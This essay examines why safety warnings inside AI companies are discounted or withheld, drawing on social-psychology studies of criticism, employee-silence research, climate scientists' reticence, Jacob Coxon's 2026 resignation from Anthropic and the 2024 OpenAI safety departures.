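A warning about a model is also a criticism of the people who built it. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read scripts in which an Australian or a foreigner made positive or negative comments about Australia. Participants tolerated criticism from fellow Australians surprisingly well but became defensive when foreigners criticized the country. The researchers called this the *intergroup sensitivity effect* and found it again among university students who read comments about students. In another experiment, they traced it to the belief that criticism from inside the group is more legitimate and constructive.

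Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, found that foreigners' experience of Australia made no difference to how defensively Australians took their criticism, which suggests that outsiders are not resisted simply for lacking knowledge. Foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there, according to the University of Queensland's *Its ok if we say it no one else can* (2004). Listeners' reactions depended on whether they thought the speaker meant to be constructive. A lack of experience did count against Australian critics.

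This is quite different from the used-car experiments, in which expertise gave even a biased source more influence. The subject may explain the difference, since the price of a car doesn't threaten anyone's pride. A manager may behave more like the car buyers when a warning seems to be about the model, and more like the Australians when it seems to be about the team. A warning like "The safety results may be misleading" could seem to be about either, because it describes a test, but the person who designed the test may take it personally.

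Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, varied the quality of a critic's argument and found that it affected how people responded to critics from their own group but not to outsiders. The result for outsiders resembles what Petty and colleagues found for writers who took the expected side. In both cases, people seem to have decided how to respond before the quality of the argument could matter.

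Many of the early studies were too small to be reliable and relied on questionnaire answers. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) ran a larger experiment and registered the plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favorable analysis afterwards. They varied whether the critic belonged to the criticized group, and whether participants belonged to that group or had no connection to it. The researchers expected bystanders to disapprove of outside critics in a questionnaire, but only committed members of the group to give something up to act on their disapproval.

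They were wrong about the bystanders, who showed an even larger effect than members of the criticized group. The effect appeared in both questionnaires and behavior. Thürmer and McCrea concluded that people are probably enforcing a general rule that you may criticize your own group but should leave other groups alone. If so, a company can't avoid the problem just by asking someone from neither camp to judge a dispute, because a neutral colleague might also think a doom-leaning engineer was out of line to criticize another team's launch.

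In related experiments in Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre's *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, people put off their own work to argue with an outsider's criticism, even when they had an incentive to finish the work. In Thürmer and McCrea's *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018), participants paid to punish outside critics. Thürmer and McCrea report in a conference summary that the five experiments on work had 656 participants in total and the five on punishment had 787, and that two large registered studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect. However, the only replication of the punishment experiments listed in an online atlas of replications is Thürmer and McCrea's own 2021 study, so an independent replication would make the finding more convincing.

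Most of these experiments used nationalities or other broad groups, and it isn't obvious who counts as an outsider inside a company. The doom-leaning engineer works for the same company as the skeptics but belongs to a different camp. Liang (2021), in *Intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, argues that the same tensions could arise in any organization with subgroups, for example when a marketing department suggests changes. On that view, colleagues who see the engineer as a fellow employee should be more tolerant of the concern than those who see the engineer as one of the safety people.

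### Dissenters within the group

Being an insider may not protect a critic who has a history of disagreeing with the rest of the group. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, compared critics from within a group who had previously followed its norms with those who had departed from them. Across two studies, criticizing the group led to worse evaluations for the critics who had departed from its norms.

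This is probably the closest match to the case of an engineer whom colleagues already know as a doomer. It would apply equally to a skeptic at a company where most people expect a catastrophe. But an engineer who gives an unusually high p(doom) at lunch has broken a norm only if colleagues think people shouldn't talk that way, not just because most of them would give a lower number.

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, which they call the *black sheep effect*. If it applied to dissenting colleagues, an employee who raised an alarm could be judged more harshly than an outside critic who said the same thing.

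*Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) looked for the effect in six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. Three used a made-up news story about basketball fans brawling at the 2016 Olympics. American participants read that either American or foreign fans had started the brawl, then rated how much those fans deserved blame and punishment. The French experiments described people who were homophobic, or who were arrogant and refused to change their minds.

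Group membership made almost no difference. The average gap was −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06), which rules out all but a very small effect in these situations. Bonetto and colleagues note that several of the best-known earlier experiments were very small, one with only 28 participants. Small studies that happen to find a large effect are more likely to be published, so the literature may exaggerate the effect.

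In *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect*, Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023) did find that people judged insiders more harshly, and they attributed this to concern for the group's cohesion. Both papers may be right if the effect depends on whether people think the misconduct is immoral and threatens to divide the group. A brawl between fans at the Olympics might not divide Americans, but an employee who accuses a company of recklessness could easily divide its staff.

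Neither result transfers easily to safety concerns raised inside a company. A homophobe and a drunken fan have done something most people condemn, whereas an engineer who reports a flaw may be doing what the company asked. The null result from Bonetto and colleagues is a reason not to assume that companies treat their own dissenters as traitors, but it is hardly evidence that dissenters get a fair hearing.

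### Colleagues who can check the work

Participants in these experiments usually knew only a few facts about the speaker, so a label was much of the information they had. But a colleague may remember five years of an engineer's reports, including the false alarms.

Better evidence from other sources should also make the label matter less. In Birnbaum and Stegner's model, one source's bias has less effect when the other information is more reliable. In the earlier example, the mechanic's friendships moved the judged value by $57. The friendships would move it by about $31 if the judge had a neutral mechanic's valuation of $550 instead of a guidebook price of $550. By analogy, a manager who got an independent check of the doom-leaning engineer's test should care less about the engineer's p(doom), but might still care somewhat.

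Knowing someone well may not help if the doubt is about their motives. Listeners didn't think the foreigners who had lived in Australia meant well, even though they knew the country. But colleagues usually have a better idea of why someone is complaining. In *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, 44 people were criticized for making selfish choices in a donation game. They assumed worse intentions from outsiders than from insiders when the critic gave no reason for the feedback, but group membership had no significant effect once the critic explained the reason. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that an engineer who has spent years helping other teams fix their models may avoid much of the suspicion a stranger would face.

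Engineers might also resemble the people in Petty's experiment who enjoy thinking hard and judged arguments on their quality, regardless of who made them. Engineering selects for such people, and an error could stop a launch. But the participants only had to read one short article. A manager with forty unread messages and a launch on Friday may skim even if they love a difficult argument.

The biggest difference is that none of the participants could test what the speaker told them. They couldn't drive the car, and no one can quickly settle whether a criticism of a whole country is right. Colleagues can run the two engineers' test themselves, so these experiments are a poor guide to how they would treat the claim about the current model. The experiments are a better guide to how people would treat the forecast about the next model, and probably apply best when that forecast reaches an executive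 who has never worked with its author and knows them only as "one of the safety people".

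## Whether speakers hold back for fear of seeming alarmist

The experiments on outside critics and biased experts cover only what happens after someone has spoken. An engineer who expects colleagues to think "of course they'd say that" may never raise a concern, in which case the company loses the warning even though nobody discounted it.

### How expected discounting keeps people quiet

Raising a concern can help once, but a label such as "doomer" may make an engineer's later concerns less likely to be believed for years. Even an engineer who doesn't care about promotion has to consider this. Suppose an engineer with no reputation yet has a 40% chance of being heard on any concern, but raising this one would earn them a label that cuts the chance to 30% for each of the next ten. The label would lead to one fewer successful warning on average (10 × 10%), while speaking now would add only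 0.4. The engineer should therefore speak only if this concern matters more than two and a half times as much as a typical later one.

The engineer may be wrong about how colleagues would react. But people who stay silent never find out, so a false belief that the company punishes people for voicing alarm can last for years.

Fear of seeming alarmist should most affect people who don't already have that reputation, such as the skeptic. The engineer who tells everyone that AI has a 40% chance of wiping out humanity has little reputation left to protect, though they may decide that speaking is pointless. In the Bayesian example, the skeptic's objection raised the chance of a flaw from 10% to 53%, so this fear could keep the company from hearing its most persuasive warnings.

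The manager may also misread the engineer's silence. In the same example, the chance of a flaw fell to 3% when the doom-leaning engineer raised no objection. If the engineer held back half of their objections at random, they would be silent about 55 of the 100 flawed releases and 630 of the 900 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after silence would be 8%. The $100,000 review is worth running whenever that chance is above 5%, but a manager who still took silence to mean 3% would cancel it.

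Some reluctance could be useful, though. If the engineer dropped 300 of their 540 objections to sound releases and only 20 of their 90 objections to flawed ones, 23% of their remaining objections would be to flawed releases, up from 14%. That works only if people drop their weakest concerns. Someone afraid of seeming alarmist might instead drop the ones that sound most like science fiction, however good the evidence.

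Many people will soften their warnings rather than speak plainly or stay silent. This can backfire if the listener already adjusts for the speaker's alarm. In the example based on the used-car experiments, a warning of 25% from the leading safety researcher left the manager less worried than before. A researcher who believed the risk was 50% but said 25% to sound reasonable would therefore have done better to say nothing.

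### How a worried majority can look calm

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a situation in which most people in a group privately hold a view, but each wrongly thinks the others disagree. At a launch meeting of ten people, for example, seven might think the launch is too risky. Each of the seven sees nine calm faces and assumes that nobody else is worried. If one of them objected, the other six would too, but none wants to be the only one. The manager asks for objections, hears none, and tells the executives that the team is comfortable. Each of the seven leaves the meeting more certain that nobody else is worried.

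Often, however, people know that their colleagues agree with them. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken describe a company whose chief executive, like the emperor in the story, has no clothes. The employees all see it and whisper about it behind closed doors, but only the foolish or naive mention it in public. Telling everyone what their colleagues think would end pluralistic ignorance, but it wouldn't help these employees, who already know and are afraid of the boss.

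### What employees keep from their bosses

The best-known evidence on why people keep quiet at work comes from Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with someone above them. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

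Many of the issues respondents kept quiet about involved pay or an incompetent colleague. The issues closest to safety concerns were problems with how the organization worked (35% of respondents), disagreement with company decisions (22.5%) and ethical or fairness issues (20%).

When Milliken and colleagues asked for reasons for holding back, 12 of the 40 people in the sample mentioned fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven mentioned damage to relationships, 10 mentioned futility and 9 mentioned retaliation. These counts are so close that their order means very little. Thirteen people mentioned their own inexperience or low rank, which the researchers counted separately from fears.

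Respondents worried about the consequences of being labeled. One woman in financial services said that it becomes very difficult to get any work done once people call you a troublemaker. Milliken and colleagues used such accounts to build a theory, which they call speculative. In this theory, once colleagues think of an employee as a troublemaker, they take his question at a meeting as an attempt to cause trouble. He loses credibility, then invitations to important discussions, then the cooperation he needs to do his job. His work suffers, which seems to confirm the label.

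This would be a serious problem for a safety researcher, who may need other teams to share their models and test results. But the study recorded only what people expected to happen, so we don't know whether they were right. The respondents were fairly young and had volunteered for a study about speaking up. The 85% figure includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, so it doesn't measure how often they did. None of the labels respondents mentioned referred to a worldview. People are called "troublemakers" for objecting, whereas an engineer can be called a "doomer" for opinions shared in casual conversation, without ever having objected to a launch.

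Few of the 34 people who had kept quiet did so because they wrongly thought they were alone in their concern (pluralistic ignorance). Twenty-six said that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which Morrison and two colleagues found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence. This fits the view that authority matters more than worldview, and fear of being labelled alarmist may not be the main cause of silence. An engineer who has no say over launches may keep quiet even if nobody would think less of them for speaking up.

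### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether fear of seeming alarmist distorts what they tell the public. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen recalls being questioned by a lawyer for car manufacturers. Hansen had said that sea level would probably rise more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing, and the lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned in conversations and emails with him.

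This might have been pluralistic ignorance, or the glaciologists might have known one another's views and preferred to let Hansen take the criticism. They might also have been worried about the ice sheets without thinking the evidence supported a figure as high as a meter. Hansen conceded he couldn't see how to prove that reticence existed.

Hansen did describe how speaking out could hurt a scientist's standing and funding. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who played down the danger also got more funding. He says that after he published his own paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized specific parts of the paper.

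But a scientist who declined to back Hansen could have had good reasons. Hansen suggested that sea level might rise about five meters this century. He assumed that ice sheets would add one centimeter between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, though he admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time. BioEd Online reported that some scientists were uncomfortable with what they saw as his impatience with the caution inherent in science. In *Dangerous Scientific Reticence* (2016), Hansen still considered scientists' reticence "widespread and severe".

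If scientists hold back, their published forecasts should tend to be too mild. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that compared forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but the rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimeters. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had predicted. However, temperature stayed within the projected range, and the IPCC's first report overestimated warming.

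Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They think fear of attack contributed but put more weight on scientists' own ideals of restraint and objectivity, because the pattern appears across many countries and began before some of the worst attacks.

One of their cases shows how a false alarm can make people more cautious about issuing warnings. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. A Washington Times editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in the winter of 2010–11.

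The forecasts alone can't show that anyone held back, because the scientists may have believed a mild forecast and been wrong. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a sea level range of 18 to 59 centimeters and stated that it left out rapid changes in ice flow because the available models couldn't predict them. The review also covers only a handful of forecasts, and some of the studies use the same data. Anyone who takes the theory too far could treat every mild forecast as proof that the truth is worse.

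Interviews come closer to showing that scientists said less than they believed. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the report. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. These are two people's impressions, but they bear directly on whether scientists' public statements matched their private beliefs. For AI, we would have to rely on such testimony almost entirely, because nobody can yet compare forecasts of catastrophe with outcomes.

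### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon made the same kind of claim about AI companies when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he feared Anthropic would compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, though he hadn't seen it do so.

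Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", a claim that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He also wrote that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Two senior colleagues supported Coxon the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on scalable oversight, wrote that developers believe AI could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

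The replies support Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic are afraid. They also weaken the idea that nobody there can say so, because Hubinger and Marks used their own names and had jobs to lose. It may have helped that Coxon spoke first, just as having someone speak first would have helped the seven worried people at the launch meeting. But Amodei had given an alarming estimate in public long before, when he put the odds of things going very badly at 25%.

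Speakers may also have innocent reasons to choose their words carefully. Someone who uses "10%" to express great uncertainty may avoid the figure in a newspaper, where readers would take it literally. And only Coxon and the people involved could check his account of the conversations.

Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of the opposite, exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them. If the critics are right, employees should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon said they sound less frightened. He also told Mills that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price.

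Axios reporters had spoken with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". That favors Coxon's account over the critics', although people who talk to reporters may want the reporters to worry too.

Other critics accepted that the fear was sincere but disputed whether it was justified. In The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus says he takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, though that doesn't make him wrong. People can hide a baseless fear, so we can learn little about the danger from evidence that they are hiding one.

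### Careful in public, blunt at work

Coxon could report these private fears only because people had told him about them. His claim is therefore evidence that senior people share their fears with colleagues but are careful with the press.

A blunt remark to a journalist can become a headline about the company, so companies tend to let employees give interviews only if they trust them to be careful. Some employees have also signed non-disparagement agreements that such a remark could breach. A blunt remark in an internal meeting carries neither risk, but it affects what a manager thinks of the speaker.

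In 2025, employees of several AI companies argued online about whether those who favored halting the race to superintelligence should say so publicly. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company and reduce his influence there. He was more hopeful about internal memos and discussions. An Anthropic researcher said he regularly expressed such views at work and didn't find that it hurt him socially, but wouldn't expect the same at other companies.

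A critic replied that if everyone keeps quiet in public to protect their influence, politicians will look to the labs for signs of danger and see none. As in the launch meeting, but on a much larger scale, each employee would be making a sensible choice, and the government would wrongly conclude that there is little danger.

The DeepMind researcher also thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree with them. This makes it hard to infer fear from silence, because an employee who doesn't call for a ban may be protecting their career or may think a ban is a bad idea.

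People who talk openly about the danger can also hesitate to propose remedies. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo says that many people in AI safety may be "too reticent to propose solutions that would hurt the AI companies too much". If he is right, an engineer might say over lunch that AI could kill everyone but still hesitate to ask for a six-week delay.

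About a quarter of the people who signed the July 2026 letter did so anonymously, which suggests that some expected that signing openly would hurt them, even though their bosses were signing too.

### What it costs to be called a doomer

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed many researchers at the leading AI companies about their hopes and fears. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that some accelerationists had turned "doomer" into something close to a slur. The word suggests a pessimist with little drive who would have kept everyone on the farm rather than allow the Industrial Revolution. According to the interview's summary, it is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

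Calling an engineer alarmist can imply that they lack ambition. In an industry that admires people who build things, that is much worse than being thought to have too high a p(doom), which an engineer might not mind. The label can therefore hurt their standing even among colleagues who share their estimate of the risk.

Sun thinks the label mainly affects young people's career choices, leading some who might have worked on safety to work on making AI more capable instead. That would leave fewer people in a position to notice a flaw, and managers couldn't fix that by listening better. Technical safety research seems better protected, partly because eminent scientists like Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

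The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have also used the word "doomer" against the AI safety community. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the insiders who blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane was talking about outside activists, but an OpenAI employee who heard him might hesitate to say anything that sounded like them.

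Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" because serious industry leaders say they see a potential for human extinction. The Information still titled its article about him *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

Sun's interviews also suggest that people may leave a lot unsaid. She asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all, whatever their politics or views on AI, said they had no idea, and many expected AI to eliminate a large number of jobs within a few years. She called this a "quiet consensus". It would be pluralistic ignorance if each researcher thought their colleagues were more optimistic, but she doesn't say whether they did. The consensus was also about jobs, which people can worry about without being doomers.

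All of this comes from one journalist's off-the-record conversations, so nobody can check how typical they were. They are better evidence of what the word means than of how many people have kept quiet because of it.

### When the skeptic stays quiet

Voicing alarm about AI can also help a career. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote in September 2026 that AI could soon bring an irreversible loss of control in which most people could die. The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. Christiano is famous enough to say what he likes, which may not be true of a new hire. But his appointment makes it hard to argue that the industry shuts out everyone who predicts disaster.

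If Marks is right that senior people at Anthropic are the most concerned, a junior employee there has a reason to sound worried. Someone who thinks the company spends too much time on imaginary dangers might keep quiet, and colleagues would take the silence for agreement. Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. An employee who doubted that the competitors were so reckless would be questioning one of the main reasons for the company's strategy.

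In the dispute over climate forecasts, for example, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had published one of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues used, but Pielke (2013) called their paper "shoddy" on his blog. Five days later, the journal that had published the paper asked him to leave its editorial board. He found the timing interesting. The timing alone doesn't show that the journal asked him to leave because of his criticism, but other scientists who doubted the paper may have concluded that it did.

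Skeptics sometimes speak up. In the 2025 discussion about halting the race, an OpenAI employee wrote that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and that he felt good about accelerating the technology. Which opinion is easier to express may differ between OpenAI and Anthropic, and between teams within each company.

A company could find out which side is holding back by running an anonymous survey that asks employees for their own p(doom) and their guess at their colleagues' average. Suppose the true average is 15%. If people typically guess 5%, the worried employees are probably hiding their views, and if they guess 30%, the skeptics probably are. A few loud colleagues could distort the guesses in either direction, so the survey should also ask employees whether they have ever kept a concern or a doubt to themselves. Nobody seems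 to have published such a survey from inside an AI company.

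## What the OpenAI safety departures of 2024 show

The most detailed public evidence from inside an AI company comes from OpenAI, which lost nearly half of its long-term safety staff in 2024. Several of them explained publicly why they left, describing warnings they had raised and requests they had made. But nobody reports how OpenAI treated the same warning from someone skeptical of AI risk, so it's hard to tell whether the employees' views on risk affected how the company responded.

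### From the board crisis to the last resignations

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within five days. Most of the old board then left, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman but soon said he regretted it. The Information reports that Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation led by the board exonerated him.

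William Saunders of the Superalignment team left in February 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit in April. Around the same time OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Sutskever announced his exit on May 14. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned within hours. OpenAI then dissolved the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other groups.

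In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked for more freedom to raise concerns in a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By late August another OpenAI cofounder, John Schulman, had left for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. In October Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned after more than six years. Obsolete's *End of an Era* calls him one of the last of the company's "AI safety old guard". OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team as he left.

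### What the leavers said

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He criticized their decisions, but didn't say that they doubted his warnings.

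Altman and Brockman thanked him and said the company had to "keep elevating our safety work". They also said they would emphasize testing models in development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. A leader with that view might give little support to a team that studies superintelligence, even if they trusted its members.

Kokotajlo came closer to describing concerns being discounted because of the camp they came from. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, quotes him as saying that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He counted about 30 people working on it before the departures and about 16 in August. He thought the people who left hadn't coordinated and were "individually giving up". He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research into AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had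 increasing influence over what could be published.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Kokotajlo suggested that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. If so, each departure makes it harder for those who remain to seem reasonable. About 30 people were roughly 4% of OpenAI's staff at the time of the board crisis, while 16 people were less than 1% of the roughly 1,700 employees it had by September 2024. An engineer whose opinions hadn't changed would have looked more unusual by the end of the year, unless many of the new hires shared them.

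Brundage left on friendlier terms. Meyer (2024) notes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Altman commented on a draft of Brundage's resignation post, and that OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future research. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and "I don't think this is a controversial statement among OpenAI's leadership." If he was right, OpenAI's leaders continued their work even though they believed this claim.

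Brundage complained that OpenAI had put growing limits on what he could publish. Kokotajlo had made much the same complaint two months earlier, which makes both accounts more convincing. But a company can restrict a paper because it believes the findings and fears bad publicity, so the limits don't show that OpenAI doubted his concerns. Brundage also wanted to leave because warnings about the urgency of AI's dangers are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He expected people outside the company to discount his warnings because he worked there.

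Meyer also offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had hired senior policy people who took over parts of Brundage's job, and a new chief economist had just taken over his economics group. Early employees at many fast-growing companies lose responsibilities in this way.

Some critics left over concerns other than extinction. The researcher Suchir Balaji quit in August after nearly four years, having concluded that OpenAI was breaking copyright law in training its models and that chatbots did society more harm than good. His case would be a useful comparison if anyone had reported whether he raised these concerns with managers and how they responded.

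### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it said that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knew how to control it. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work said the team never got close to that. When the team asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

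In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman and OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and the blogger Zvi quotes its passages on the team in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher said most of that came from the oldest and worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

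The promised 20% was a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the 1–2% seems to be a share of what it had later. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI's capacity had tripled, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one, which would keep the promise if it meant 5% a year.

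But Murati doesn't seem to have defended the allocation that way. The New Yorker reports that when Leike complained to her, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

"Never realistic" is an objection to the cost. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Murati thought Leike was exaggerating the danger, and the company's own announcement had been as alarming as any concern he asked it to act on. This fits the view that authority and money matter more than worldview.

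Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its chips. He shared the team's worries about superintelligence, so if his requests did better than Leike's, the difference was his standing in the company. He never returned to work after the board crisis. Five sources said the shortage got worse around then, which is compatible with another source's account that the team had struggled for chips from the start.

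We'd learn more if we knew how often executives refused extra chips to other research teams. If they refused a group with no near-term product, such as one studying better training methods, just as often, the cause was probably a shortage of chips. If they gave that group what it wanted, a shortage alone wouldn't explain why they treated the safety team differently, although they might have expected the other research to produce results sooner. Nobody seems to have published the figures.

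### Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner's case involves an internal concern in the strict sense, because he gave people at OpenAI a written warning and they responded. He gave his side of it on a podcast in June 2024, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important algorithms. He showed it to colleagues and some leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

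He says the board then "hassled leadership about security", that the leaders were very unhappy with him, and that human resources gave him an official warning. By his account, people believed the memo. Some leaders welcomed it before it went to the board, and the board took it seriously enough to ask questions. He got into trouble for taking it to the board, which a skeptic with the same memo might also have done.

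OpenAI fired him some months later, saying he had shared a document containing sensitive information with outside researchers. He says that he had removed anything sensitive, that sharing such drafts was normal, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, though the company had already published a similar timeline. He also says OpenAI told him he would have got only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI didn't respond to Transformer's request for comment, so the only public information is his account and the accusation of "leaking".

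The evidence that Aschenbrenner's camp mattered comes from his account of an interview with a lawyer before he was fired. He says the lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, AGI and whether the government should be involved in AGI, and asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he had done during the board crisis, when he was one of the few employees who didn't sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

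A lawyer looking into a leak might ask about someone's opinions to establish a motive. Still, asking whether a whole team is loyal treats its members as a single faction. The question also suggests a kind of distrust missing from the example of the two engineers. A manager could believe everything in the doom-leaning engineer's note and still worry that the engineer will share it with others.

Izmailov's firing adds little evidence. OpenAI accused him of leaking too, and he had also spent time on the safety team, though he was working on reasoning when he was fired. But he had signed the letter supporting Altman early on, so failing to sign can't have been the reason. He doesn't appear to have given a public account like Aschenbrenner's.

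### What the 2026 trial added

Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company, arguing that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Several people involved in the board crisis testified at the trial in the spring of 2026. The witnesses talked more about whether Altman told the truth than about Doomers trying to seize OpenAI from Boomers, which is how one popular account describes the crisis.

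Hemmadi's *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he voted to fire Altman over longstanding concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management style. He changed sides because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and he feared the company would be destroyed. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a 52-page document he had compiled. Tech Brew reports that one of his memos began by listing patterns in Altman's behavior, starting with "Lying".

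McCauley, a former board member, testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). By the likelihood-ratio argument, Murati's complaint is more informative because she was not an ally of the safety team and had helped deny it its chips. But she had founded a rival company by then, so her testimony should be treated with some caution.

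Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said there were misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

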